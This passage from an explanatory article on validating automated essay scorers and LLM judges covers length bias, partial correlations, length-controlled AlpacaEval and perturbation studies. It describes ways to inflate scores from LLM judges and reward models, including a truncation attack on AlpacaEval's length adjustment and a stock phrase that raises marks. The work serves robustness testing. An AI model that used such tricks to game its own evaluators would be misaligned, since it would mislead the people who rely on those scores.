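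In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and method, the machine mark minus the human mark fell as essays got longer, so the LLMs' poorer performance than a word count doesn't mean that they were counting words. For example, one model's overall marks were too high by 22% of the score range for the shortest quarter of the essays and too low by 7% for the longest quarter. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that such small models make too little use of length, whereas other researchers have found that large LLMs favor long answers.

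Inaccurate scoring could also explain part of this pattern. Human marks tend to rise with essay length and random marks do not, so random marks would be too high for short essays and too low for long ones compared with human marks. The LLMs' marks were not random, but they were inaccurate enough for the same effect to contribute. The pattern also doesn't show that the longest essays deserved the higher marks that human raters gave them.

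An automated scorer can agree with raters better than word count does and still rely on length. A program that combines length with a few useful features will usually agree with raters better than length alone does, but padding a response will still raise its score.

### Essays with the same human rating

A more direct check compares how strongly machine marks and human ratings each correlate with response length. Suppose the correlation with length is 0.70 for machine marks and 0.60 for human ratings, and the marks and ratings correlate with each other at 0.75. The machine marks follow length more closely than the ratings do, but some of their correlation with length is expected because they also correlate with ratings that follow length.

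The partial correlation removes that part. Roughly speaking, it measures how closely machine marks follow length among essays with the same human rating. If *a* is the correlation between machine marks and length, *b* the correlation between human ratings and length, and *c* the correlation between machine marks and human ratings, then

partial correlation = (*a* − *bc*) ÷ √((1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²))

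Here *bc* is 0.60 × 0.75, or 0.45, so the numerator is 0.25. The denominator is √(0.64 × 0.4375), or 0.53, and the partial correlation is 0.47. When two essays have the same human rating, the machine therefore tends to give the longer one a higher mark.

This would be strong evidence of reliance on length if the ratings were exact. Suppose instead that the ratings contain random error and have a reliability of 0.70, as in the PRMSE example, meaning that 70% of their variance comes from the true ratings. Suppose also that a machine reproduces the true ratings perfectly and that the true ratings correlate with length at 0.60. The random error lowers the correlation of the ratings with length to 0.50 and their correlation with the machine marks to 0.84. The partial correlation is then (0.60 − 0.42)/0.47, or 0.38, although the machine adds nothing for length beyond what the raters add on average.

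The reason is that two essays with the same single rating may have different true ratings. The longer one probably has the higher true rating, because true ratings rise with length, and an accurate machine will mark it higher. A developer who has two ratings for a sample of essays can correct for this by dividing *b* and *c* by the square root of the reliability before using the formula. With a reliability of 0.70, the partial correlation in the original example falls from 0.47 to 0.18.

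The same three correlations can also support the scorer. Length alone explains 0.60², or 36%, of the variance in the ratings. A regression on both length and the machine marks explains 57%, so the machine marks contain information about the ratings that a word count does not.

None of these calculations can reveal the raters' preference for length if it affects the machine scores equally. Comparing essays with the same human rating shows only the additional effect of length on the machine scores. This additional effect is not necessarily a fault, because the machine scores may reflect some development of ideas that the raters missed.

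### Do LLMs care less about length than people do?

Kucia and colleagues compared human marks with those from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta that they prompted without marked examples. On ASAP 2.0, a collection of essays by American students, the correlation between marks and essay length was 0.47 for the model and 0.71 for the human markers. The researchers took this difference as a sign that the model followed the rubric more strictly than people did.

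A noisier scorer would produce the same drop, because random error lowers the correlation of marks with everything, including length. If the model's marks were the human marks plus random error, their correlation with length would equal the human marks' correlation with length multiplied by the correlation between the two sets of marks.

Kucia and colleagues reported QWK instead of that last correlation, but one can recover it from the other figures they gave. With *s* and *t* for the standard deviations of the human and machine marks, and *D* for the difference between their averages,

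correlation = QWK × (*s*² + *t*² + *D*²) ÷ (2*st*)

For ASAP 2.0, with a prompt that named only the quality to be scored and the scale, QWK was 0.533, the two sets of scores had standard deviations of 1.01 and 0.72, and the model's average was 0.39 points too low. These figures imply a correlation of 0.62 between the model's scores and the human marks, and a prompt with the full rubric gives almost the same value, 0.61. Since the human marks correlate with length at 0.71, a noisy copy of them would correlate with length at 0.62 × 0.71, or 0.44, slightly less than the 0.47 that Kucia and colleagues observed.

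If the human marks contain random error, a noisy copy of the true ratings would follow length more closely than a copy of those marks. Correcting for this means dividing the expected correlation with length by the reliability of the human marks. The table gives the expected correlation for perfectly reliable human marks and for an assumed reliability of 0.80. The estimates for DREsS and ELLIPSE, the two collections of essays by learners of English, are rough because they are averages over several traits.

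| | ASAP 2.0 | DREsS | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human marks and length | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Model marks and length | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Model marks and human marks, estimated | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Expected for a noisy copy, reliability 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Expected for a noisy copy, reliability 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

Noise alone would produce most of the gap between people and model on ASAP 2.0. Whether it explains the whole gap depends on how reliable the human marks were, which Kucia and colleagues could not estimate because they had only one reference mark per essay. Their inference may be right, but the two correlations don't establish it.

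In the other two collections, the model probably did respond to essay length, or to something that goes with it, such as fluency. A scorer that agrees with the raters only moderately should follow length much less closely than they do. On DREsS, the model followed it just as closely, and Kucia and colleagues called the correlations effectively identical. On ELLIPSE, its marks correlated with length about three times as strongly as a noisy copy of the raters' marks would.

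Kucia and colleagues considered strictness a bigger problem than length. On ELLIPSE, the model's grammar marks averaged 1.04 points below the human marks on a five-point scale. That difference is 1.5 standard deviations, ten times the usual limit. QWK for grammar was only 0.20. They suggested that the model graded mainly on formal correctness, while the raters were lenient as long as the message was clear. The prompt also didn't mention that the writers were learners.

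Grammar is part of what this mark is supposed to measure, so harshness towards errors is not in itself construct-irrelevant. If the model deducted the same amount from everyone, a developer could add it back. By the formula above, removing the average difference would raise QWK for grammar from 0.20 to about 0.49. Kucia and colleagues recommended corrections of this kind, based on a small set of human-marked essays. Such a correction would not change the correlation with length.

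### Measures that do not come from the same essays

All the checks so far treat ratings of the scored essays as the standard. Powers and colleagues compared machine and human marks with other evidence of how well people write. Their participants were prospective graduate students, about 900 of whom had written one GRE essay of each type. The students also submitted two papers from their courses, reported their grades, and compared their writing with that of their peers. The e-rater of the time, an earlier program than V.2, scored the GRE essays. These are the correlations between the essay marks and some of the other measures:

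| Measure | Two human readers | One human reader | E-rater | E-rater and one reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course papers, marked by trained readers | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Grades in courses with much writing | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Self-comparison with peers | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reported accomplishments in writing | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Even a perfect writing test would not correlate highly with these measures, since they are unreliable themselves. The self-comparison was the least reliable, with a correlation of 0.19 between answers on two occasions. Comparing the columns is therefore more informative than looking at the size of the correlations. E-rater did worse than two readers on every measure in the table except accomplishments, and usually worse than one reader. Adding it to a single reader helped slightly, though less than adding a second reader.

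E-rater's marks correlated with the combined marks of the human readers at 0.74. If e-rater's marks were the readers' marks plus random error, they should correlate with the course papers at 0.74 × 0.38, or 0.28, and with grades in writing courses at 0.25. The actual correlations were 0.24 and 0.27, so in this study e-rater's marks were much like a less accurate version of the readers' marks. The researchers mentioned several possible causes, including training data that fell short of what e-rater normally needed and the program's tendency to avoid very high or very low marks.

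Outside measures can be used to detect a shared bias only if they are free of it, and the readers and lecturers in this study may also have favoured long papers. Powers and colleagues cite an earlier study by Petersen that avoids this problem by comparing marks for prospective teachers' essays with their results on a test of editing and recognising errors, which required no long answers. The machine marks correlated with this test at 0.47, with a reading test at 0.39 and with a mathematics test at 0.30. For human marks, the correlations were 0.45, 0.43 and 0.36.

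The machine marks were thus most closely related to the other writing test and least to mathematics, as they should be. But that test measures editing, which is only part of writing. A scorer that gave too much weight to grammar and too little to argument could still correlate strongly with it. The result is therefore better evidence against pure reliance on length than against construct underrepresentation.

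Powers and colleagues describe another study, in which Landauer and colleagues scored essays with latent semantic analysis, a method that compares patterns of vocabulary. The outside measure was a short-answer test of how well students understood their essay topic. The machine scores correlated with the test at 0.81 and the human scores at 0.70. The program was the better scorer if the essay was meant to measure knowledge of the topic, but if it was meant to measure writing, the same correlation would be a reason to worry that the program rewarded knowledge instead.

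### Subtracting the effect of length

Chatbot developers have a similar problem with length when they use one LLM to judge another's answers. Some of them measure the effect of length and also remove it from the score. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely known version of this adjustment. In AlpacaEval, an LLM and a baseline model respond to the same 805 instructions. For each pair of responses, a judge LLM estimates the probability that the tested LLM's response is better, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. The baseline was a version of GPT-4. Its win rate against itself was 50%, but this rose to 64.3% when it was told to be as detailed as possible and fell to 22.9% when it was told to be concise.

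The adjustment uses a regression that predicts the judge's preferences:

probability of winning = logistic(*m* + *w* × tanh(*d*) + *i*)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−*x*), turns any number into a probability. The term *m* is the model's general quality compared with the baseline, and *i* is the effect of the instruction's difficulty on the comparison. The difference in length, *d*, is measured in standard deviations, and *w* is its weight. The tanh function flattens out for large values, so each additional stretch of text counts for less. After fitting the regression, the researchers set *d* to zero to calculate what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long.

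Suppose *m* is −0.4, *w* is 0.8, *i* is zero, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the sum is −0.4 + 0.61, or 0.21, and the probability of winning is 55%. Removing the length term lowers it to 40%, so the model goes from slightly better than the baseline to clearly worse.

With this adjustment, the baseline's win rate varied only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The evidence for this improvement is suggestive but not conclusive (*p* = 0.07), and the voters may themselves favour long answers.

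Similar adjustments have since spread to rankings based on human votes. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, added response length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages to the regression that turns votes into scores. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on users' choices that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting.

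The adjustment can also remove credit for real quality. The regression estimates *w* from whether a model does better on instructions where its answers are relatively long. If those answers are long because they contain more useful content, *w* includes some of the benefit of that content. The concise answers may also have lost because they left out something useful, in which case some of the original gap between 22.9% and 64.3% was justified.

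Dubois and colleagues demonstrated the difficulty with an attack. They cut most of a model's answers down to a few characters and left intact only those that were good and about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributed the poor quality of the short answers to their length. The model's real win rate was 3.7%, but its adjusted rate was 25.9%. A penalty that discourages large values of *w* reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the real rate.

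Length still has some effect on scores after the adjustment. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's adjusted win rate changed from 23% to 29% just from asking for different lengths. The paper argues that the right length is often undefined, and that it is better to state a limit in the instruction and judge whether the answer keeps to it. An essay test can do the same by setting a word limit.

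The simplest form of the adjustment would penalise good writers if it were applied to essays. If a perfect scorer's marks equal skill in arguing, and skill again correlates with length at 0.4, a regression of the marks on length alone gives a weight of 0.4, even though the scorer ignores length. Subtracting that effect lowers the correlation between marks and skill from 1.00 to 0.92. A student whose essay is two standard deviations longer than average because it answers more objections would lose 0.8 points. The developer would need to subtract only the part of the effect unrelated to skill, and a regression on unedited essays cannot isolate that part without a separate measure of skill.

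## Evidence from controlled edits

An experimenter can separate length from skill by padding an essay without improving its argument and having the program mark both versions. Jansen and colleagues did something similar with spelling, but each of their trainees saw only one version of an essay because people would recognise it the second time. Marking one version doesn't affect how a scoring program marks the next, so it can mark every version of every essay.

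*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) illustrates how a correlation between length and score can mislead. Six LLM judges marked answers that two other LLMs had written. With every judge, longer answers to the same question tended to score higher (median rank correlations were between 0.60 and 0.74). Yet one writer's answers were about 2.3 times as long as the other's, and the two writers' average scores were almost equal, at 0.875 and 0.868. Longer answers to a given question probably scored higher because they covered more of the rubric. The comparison between writers leaves some doubt, because the wordier writer might have covered fewer points and made up for it through length. Scoring a short and a long version of the same answer would remove that doubt.

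### Changing one feature and scoring again

The researcher collects answers to several tasks, from weak to strong, and has the program mark them. Software or a person then changes one feature of every answer and keeps the rest as constant as possible. The program marks the edited answers, and the researcher subtracts each answer's original mark from its new one. In an ETS patent, *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines* (2019), Higgins, Bejar and colleagues call the average of these differences the "score lift".

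The sample has to cover several tasks because a scorer may weight features differently for each. It also has to cover the whole range of marks because the same edit can affect weak and strong answers differently. An answer that already has the top mark can't gain from padding, so a sample of only excellent answers wouldn't show that a scorer rewards length.

Comparing each answer with its edited version also makes the result more precise. If the marks before and after an edit correlate at 0.9, the uncertainty in the average change is only about a third of what it would be with two separate groups of the same size. If an LLM does the scoring, the researcher should also score the unedited answers twice, because some marks may change even when the text does not.

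### Edits that should move the mark

Adding padding or misspellings to an essay should not change its mark for argument. A program that gave every essay a 3 would pass every such test, so an audit also needs edits that should change the mark, such as deleting a reason or adding an answer to an objection. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) makes the same distinction for models that rate chatbot answers: they should be sensitive to the attributes that determine quality and unaffected by those that merely accompany it.

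*Judging the Judges* (2026) used both kinds of edit on LLMs that choose the better of two answers. In 50 pairs, one answer was a longer version of the other with more elaboration but no new facts. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other stopped after about 40% of the text. The choices one would expect depend on what the judge responds to:

| The judge responds to | Original or padded answer | Complete or shortened answer |
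|---|---|---|
| Length only | Prefers the padded one | Prefers the complete one |
| Quality only | No preference, or prefers the original | Prefers the complete one |
| Neither | No preference | No preference |

Neither column alone is enough to identify the judge. Three LLMs chose the complete answer in 88 to 100% of cases, but all three also leaned towards the padded answers.

Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, applied eight edits to essays by learners of English. They based the edits on correctness, complexity of language, and organisation, the criteria that five scoring rubrics had in common. The table shows how much each of six edits changed the average mark of 1,100 TOEFL essays, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on 9,900 rated essays. They gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 a prompt without marked examples.

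| Edit | Expected change | BERT | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct all errors | Up | +1.03 | +0.92 | +0.64 |
| Misspell words in half the sentences | Down | −0.92 | −0.80 | −0.56 |
| Make vocabulary and sentences more elaborate | Up | +0.42 | +0.66 | +1.19 |
| Make vocabulary and sentences simpler | Down | −0.69 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Shuffle sentences within paragraphs | Down | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
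| Shuffle sentences across the essay | Down | −0.01 | −0.29 | −0.19 |
| *QWK with human ratings, unedited essays* | | *0.74* | *0.38* | *0.39* |

BERT agreed with the raters far better than the prompted LLMs did, but putting all the sentences in random order hardly changed its scores. A developer who tested only for agreement would have chosen BERT, and adding a test for robustness to irrelevant changes would have revealed no problem in this case.

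The signs of the score changes in the table are easier to interpret than their sizes. No human raters marked the shuffled essays, so nobody knows whether GPT-4's drop of 0.29 was about right or much too small. Many exam essays list separate reasons, and some of these essays may still read fairly well after shuffling. To learn how far a mark should move, a developer needs trained raters to mark the edited versions too.

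A drop in the mark also doesn't prove that the program recognised the particular quality the edit damaged. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) took 26 highly rated answers from a Taiwanese test of academic English and had an LLM damage one quality at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary, while keeping the length within 10% of the original. They then compared the internal numbers that 25 open language models produced for the original and damaged versions, which gave a direction of change for each quality.

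If a model judged grammar separately, pushing its internal numbers in the grammar direction should have helped an answer with damaged grammar more than pushing them in the vocabulary direction. The advantage was only about 2% of the effect. The models seemed to use something closer to a single measure of overall quality, which Huang and colleagues compared to the halo effect in human ratings. These models had at most about 10 billion parameters and no training in following instructions, so commercial scorers may behave differently. But the result suggests that developers of any program that reports several marks should check that damaging an answer's grammar lowers only the grammar mark.

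### Edits that change more than intended

An edit can also change an answer's meaning by accident. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had the open LLM Qwen 2.5 72B grade school science answers, then used software to replace words with supposed synonyms. This edit reduced agreement with the reference grades more than any other they tried. In one answer about an electric circuit, "The motor will go on" became "The alarm will go off", and the LLM correctly marked the new version wrong. A developer who looked only at the average would have counted this as oversensitivity to vocabulary.

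Correcting spelling carries a similar risk. *The Influence of Spelling Errors on Content Scoring Performance* (Horbach, Ding and Zesch, 2017) describes a student who was asked how to improve an experiment and wrote that the students "could have impared" it. The student meant "improved", but a spelling checker that picked the nearest dictionary word would choose "impaired" and reverse the meaning of a sensible answer.

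LLM rewrites read more naturally than word-by-word substitutions, but they change more at once. In one example from Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo made a student's essay about opening a shop more elaborate, and the paragraph breaks disappeared. A fall in the mark could then reflect worse organisation instead of harder words. The researchers checked their rewrites with seven measures, including length, sentence complexity and error rate, and with a similarity score based on an LLM's numerical representation of each text. The similarity was about 0.94 for corrected essays, 0.82 to 0.85 for simplified ones and 0.75 to 0.76 for elaborate ones. Such scores help identify rewrites that have drifted far from the original, but they are less useful for finding a missing "not", which reverses a claim while leaving nearly all of the essay the same. Translating a text into another language and back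 is another popular way to reword it, but *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for generating such edits, cautions that the text drifts more when the other language is more distant.

Some side effects cancel if the researcher has an LLM rewrite an answer twice and compares the two rewrites. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, noticed that GPT-4o nearly always fixed typos when they asked it to change something else. Suppose simple wording lowers an answer's mark by 0.1, but any rewrite also removes typos, which raises it by 0.2. An elaborate answer with typos gets 3.0, and its simplified version gets 3.0 − 0.1 + 0.2, or 3.1, so simple wording appears to help. If the LLM then makes the simplified version elaborate again, the result gets 3.2, because the typos are still gone. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that simple wording lowers the mark by 0.1.

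Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased if the side effects are the same in both directions and simply add to the effect of interest. An LLM that drops an idea whenever it simplifies, but never when it elaborates, would violate these conditions.

People still have to read a sample of the pairs. They should see both versions side by side, without the program's marks, and list the reasons or actions in each. Asking them only for a mark would be riskier, since spelling and style can influence human marks for content. The developer should discard faulty pairs before the program scores them, because a developer who has seen the scores may be tempted to find fault mainly with the pairs that gave an unwelcome result.

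### 545 answers to a judgement test

Walsh and Ivan carried out one of the fullest published studies of this kind. They work for Acuity Insights, which administers a test mainly for giving students feedback on skills such as collaboration and problem-solving, and they examined only that company's scorer. The scorer uses a regression to weight judgements from several models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Marks ran from 1 to 5.

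For each of the 30 questions, the researchers divided the scale into ten equal bands, sorted the answers into them by the machine's mark, and randomly chose up to two from each band. Some bands were empty for some questions, which left 545 answers from 318 students. The average mark was 3.11, with a standard deviation of 1.17. About 80% of the students described their English as native or functionally native, so the study provides little evidence about second-language writers.

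In the first experiment, the researchers added text to the end of each answer:

| Added text | Average words | Average mark | *d* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 | – |
| A copy of the answer | 107.4 | 2.82 | −0.24 (−0.33 to −0.16) |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 61.6 | 3.09 | −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.07) |
| A restatement of the scenario | 95.7 | 3.12 | 0.01 (−0.08 to 0.09) |
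| A stock phrase | 66.0 | 3.28 | 0.16 (0.08 to 0.24) |

Here *d* is based on the spread of the marks, so 0.10 corresponds to a little over a tenth of a point. Restating the scenario made the answers 77% longer but barely changed the average mark. This is good evidence that the scorer doesn't give higher marks for length alone.

The stock phrase, a promise to handle the situation in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner", raised the average by 0.17 points. Walsh and Ivan point out that the phrase has some relevant content. But a student can memorise it and add it to any answer, and promising to be respectful is weaker evidence of skill than describing a respectful way to settle a disagreement. The researchers tried only one phrase, so the effect of several together might be larger or might level off.

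### Spelling errors

In the next experiment, software altered characters at random, making 40% substitutions, 30% deletions and 30% insertions. The second column of the table shows how many five-letter words would remain unchanged at each rate of alteration.

| Characters altered | Five-letter words left intact | Average mark | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 3.06 | −0.04 |
| 10% | 59% | 3.21 | 0.09 |
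| 20% | 33% | 3.08 | −0.02 |
| 30% | 17% | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| 35% | 12% | 2.80 | −0.25 |
| 40% | 8% | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| 50% | 3% | 1.70 | −1.28 |

Marks changed little until about 35% of the characters were wrong, far more than a student would normally get wrong. The steep fall after that isn't necessarily a fault, since a reader could no longer tell what many of the answers proposed. Walsh and Ivan call random errors a worst case because real misspellings follow patterns that make them easier to recognise. Real misspellings may still be worse in some respects, since one like "impared" can point to the wrong word even though only about one letter is wrong.

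The rise at 10% is odd, because misspelling words shouldn't improve an answer. With this many comparisons, chance will occasionally produce such a result, so small values of *d* elsewhere in the study, in either direction, may not mean much.

Earlier content scorers coped with ordinary misspellings too, for a different reason. Horbach and colleagues trained a conventional scorer for each of ten questions from a collection of American school answers, using counts of words, short word sequences and short letter sequences. Students misspelled about 2.3% of words, and correcting them left the average QWK with human marks at 0.68. When the researchers misspelled up to half of the words at random, agreement fell substantially, especially for a version that used only whole words. That version treats "expirment" and "experiment" as unrelated, but a scorer that counts letter sequences can use the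 ones they share, such as "exp" and "men".

Students' real misspellings harmed scoring less than random ones. Students often misspell a word in the same way ("streched" occurred 117 times in answers to one question), so a scorer can learn a common misspelling like any other word.

Altering half of all words is a smaller change than it sounds when compared with Walsh and Ivan's figures, because altering about 13% of characters would already affect half of all five-letter words. The two studies also measured different things. Horbach and colleagues measured agreement with raters, which can stay the same overall even if the few badly misspelled answers lose marks. In their data, QWK was 0.66 for all answers in one analysis and 0.62 for those with at least three errors.

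Not all LLMs ignore spelling, either. Deng and colleagues found that typos measurably reduced the accuracy of Qwen 2.5, even though its task was to judge scientific content. Walsh and Ivan caution that their result may not extend to models weaker than those they used.

### Reading level

To vary the style, Walsh and Ivan had GPT-5 mini rewrite every answer six times at different reading levels. They measured reading level with the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which rises with the number of words per sentence and syllables per word. One student had proposed that Alex and Kendra outline a rough timeline and then hold a short meeting to adjust it. The simplest version, in which Alex and Kendra "make a simple plan with dates" and then meet to change it, received the same score as the original, 4.6.

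| Average reading grade | Average words | Average mark | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 42.3 | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| 4.7 | 47.1 | 3.00 | −0.09 |
| 6.5 | 48.9 | 3.05 | −0.05 |
| 7.6 | 48.2 | 3.10 | −0.01 |
| 8.6 | 47.7 | 3.08 | −0.02 |
| 10.5 (original answers) | 54.0 | 3.11 | – |
| 13.2 | 48.9 | 3.22 | 0.10 |

The researchers concluded that vocabulary and sentence structure mattered little, because sets of answers up to about six grades apart got similar marks. This is fair for differences of that size, but the marks rise almost steadily down the table, and the simplest and most elaborate versions differ by 0.33 points, or about 0.29 standard deviations.

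Lost content could explain part of this. The simplest versions are about 12 words shorter than the originals, so GPT-5 mini may have dropped a detail that mattered. A safer comparison is between the sets at grades 7.6 and 13.2, which average 48 and 49 words. The more elaborate set scored higher by a *d* of 0.11, so the scorer may give slightly higher scores to sophisticated language. The effect is much smaller than in Wang and colleagues' study, where Llama 3 scored TOEFL essays 1.19 points higher after GPT-4 Turbo made their language more elaborate. Language was part of the construct in that study, unlike in the Acuity test.

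### Answers to the wrong question

The last experiment was the only one that should have lowered the marks. Walsh and Ivan paired each answer with a question it was not written for. When the new question tested a different skill, the average mark fell from 3.11 to 1.69 (*d* = −1.33). When it tested the same skill in a different scenario, the average fell to 2.38 (*d* = −0.62).

This design has an advantage over the others because the answers stay the same, so their length, spelling and vocabulary can't explain any of the change in marks. A scorer that used only such features would have given every answer its original mark, so the drop of 1.42 points shows that this scorer used the question.

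The smaller drop is harder to judge. An answer that suggests a group meeting shows some understanding of collaboration, even if it names the wrong people. Part of the credit may be deserved if the construct is collaboration in general, but 2.38 seems generous if students have to respond to the particular situation, especially because a student could learn one good answer about teamwork and reuse it. Only 13.2% of these answers got the lowest mark, compared with 35.0% when the skill was different and 3.7% when the question was correct.

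Swapping the question is also a very large change, so it doesn't show whether the mark would fall if someone deleted only the meeting from the answer about Alex and Kendra. A developer who wanted to show that the scorer measures collaboration would need smaller edits like that, each adding or removing one relevant action.

### No detectable effect or a negligible one

When a 95% confidence interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with an effect large enough to matter. A study with five answers would find no significant effect for almost any edit, so a nonsignificant result alone doesn't show that the edited feature has no effect on scores.

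To show that an effect is negligible, the developer first decides how large an effect would be acceptable, then checks whether the whole interval lies inside that margin. Suppose the margin is 0.10 in either direction. Walsh and Ivan did not set one, so this value only illustrates the method. Here are some of their results:

| Edit | *d* (95% confidence interval) | Differs from zero? | Inside ±0.10? |
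|---|---|---|---|
| Restated scenario | 0.01 (−0.08 to 0.09) | No | Yes |
| Reading grade 7.6 | −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.08) | No | Yes |
| Sentence naming the skill | −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.07) | No | On the edge |
| 5% of characters altered | −0.04 (−0.12 to 0.05) | No | Not shown |
| 15% of characters altered | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.12) | No | Not shown |
| Reading grade 6.5 | −0.05 (−0.14 to 0.03) | No | Not shown |
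| Stock phrase | 0.16 (0.08 to 0.24) | Yes | No |

"Not shown" means that the study can't tell whether the effect is too large. With 5% of the characters altered, for example, the true effect could be zero or −0.12. With a margin of 0.20, every edit in the table except the stock phrase would pass, so the developer has to choose the margin before seeing the results. The choice should depend on what the marks are for. A tenth of a standard deviation hardly matters in feedback on a practice test, but near a pass mark it could change the result for some students.

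Researchers often use a 90% interval for this purpose because they run two tests, one for whether the effect is above the lower limit and one for whether it is below the upper limit, each with a 5% risk of error. The 90% interval for the effect of the sentence naming the skill would fall inside the margin.

The published intervals are probably wider than necessary. Their widths match a standard formula that uses only *d* and the number of answers, not how much the individual changes vary. If the marks before and after an edit correlate above 0.5, as one would expect when the edit adds a sentence, the real uncertainty is smaller. To fit an interval around a true effect of 0.05 inside the margin, a developer would need about 1,540 answers by the standard formula, but only about 310 if the marks correlate at 0.9.

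### What an average can hide

If an edit raises half of the marks by 0.5 and lowers the other half by 0.5, its average effect is zero. Readers could not tell from that average, or from even a narrow interval around it, that every student's mark had changed. Walsh and Ivan report averages and standard deviations but not the individual changes.

The stock phrase probably raised the marks of weak answers more than those of strong ones. The average rose from 3.11 to 3.28, and the standard deviation fell from 1.17 to 1.02, so the marks moved closer together. If the new marks were a linear function of the old ones, an answer marked 1.5 would rise to about 1.9, while one marked 4.5 would stay at 4.5. Some narrowing would occur even without an edit, because the researchers selected answers by machine mark, and answers with unusually low marks tend to score slightly higher when rescored. But adding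 the sentence naming the skill or the restated scenario reduced the standard deviation only to 1.15 and 1.14 respectively, so rescoring alone is unlikely to explain the drop to 1.02. The average increase of 0.17 therefore probably understates how much the phrase helps students who write weak answers.

Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014), in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*, found that substituting words raised some e-rater scores and lowered others. They replaced 5% of the words in each of a set of GRE essays on eight questions with longer, rarer ones, as a student might in the last few minutes of a test. To make the simulation realistic, they drew a separate short list of replacements for each writer from 701 candidates and adjusted the endings of the new words to fit the sentence.

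Most essays gained nothing, but 10 to 15% of low-scoring essays gained at least one point on the six-point scale, and up to almost 30% of high-scoring essays lost a point. An overall average would have hidden these opposite changes and made the scorer look steadier than it was. E-rater's features for word length and rare words explain the gains. Its vocabulary-matching features may explain the losses, because a rare synonym can replace a word that strong essays on the topic usually contain.

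A developer can reveal such patterns by reporting the average change separately for low, middle and high marks, and the share of answers whose marks changed by more than a meaningful amount, such as half a point.

### Why did duplication help in one study and hurt in another?

Pasting a copy of an answer after the original changes only its length, but two studies found opposite effects on scores. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based AES*, found that it raised the marks given by a DeBERTa-based scorer by an average of 0.93 on a six-point scale. Walsh and Ivan found that the same edit lowered marks by an average of 0.29 on a five-point scale.

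The most obvious difference between the scorers is what each learned from human ratings. If DeBERTa learned from ratings that followed length as closely as those of the American essays that Kucia and colleagues examined, training would have rewarded it for scoring longer essays higher. The ratings may also not have taught it to penalize repetition, since students rarely repeat a whole essay within one document.

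Ratings also influenced the Acuity scorer, but only through the weights on its features. A feature such as considering several people's perspectives has a few fixed levels, and repeating the same perspectives doesn't move an answer to a higher level, which explains why the marks didn't rise. They fell, so at least one LLM judgement must have become less favourable. Walsh and Ivan suggest that the repetition made the answers less clear.

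Whether that drop is appropriate depends on the construct. The test covers communication, so a scorer might reasonably penalise needless repetition on a question about communicating clearly. On a question about collaboration, repeating the text doesn't make the student's plan any worse, and a student who pasted it twice by mistake would lose marks for something other than collaboration. The result shows that this scorer doesn't reward duplication, but not that the scorer ignores duplication.

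The effect of wordiness also differs between underlying models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which are trained to predict which of two chatbot answers is better. Each model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. DeBERTa chose correctly 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was the wordy one, but only 49.5% when it was the concise one. Four reward models built on larger LLMs showed the opposite pattern. One of them, with 8 billion parameters, was right 71.0% of the time when the correct solution was wordy and 84.9% when it was concise.

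All five models had learned from comparisons between answers, so training on judgements of quality doesn't always produce a preference for length. But they did not all learn from the same comparisons, and DeBERTa's training data may explain its result as much as its size does. The duplication studies also used different kinds of answers. Walsh and Ivan doubled judgement-test responses of about 54 words, while Ravindran and Choi doubled essays, where raters expect ideas to take some space to develop.

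Researchers could separate these explanations by fine-tuning DeBERTa on the human ratings from the judgement test and duplicating the same 545 answers. If its marks rose, the essays could not be the whole explanation, because the texts and ratings would be the same ones used for the Acuity scorer. If they didn't rise, the ratings or the type of answer would be a more likely cause than the model. In the reverse experiment, an LLM would judge the features of Ravindran and Choi's essays, and a regression would be fitted to their raters' marks. Both experiments could use existing data and models, but the companies and researchers who hold the data would have to share it.

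## Evidence from attempts to earn undeserved scores

In a challenge study, the researcher invites people, or builds a program, to find any way of getting a mark that a response doesn't deserve. This can expose weaknesses that the scorer's developers never suspected, whereas a controlled edit can reveal only a weakness that the researcher thought to test.

A challenge study can also expose tricks too rare to affect agreement statistics much. Suppose a scorer has a QWK of 0.75 with human ratings, the standard deviation of the marks is one point, and 2% of students learn a trick that adds a full point to their marks. QWK falls only to about 0.74, and the average mark rises by 0.02 points. A challenge study could find the trick, but to learn how often students get undeserved marks, a developer needs evidence from the essays of real test takers.

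### Experts against e-rater

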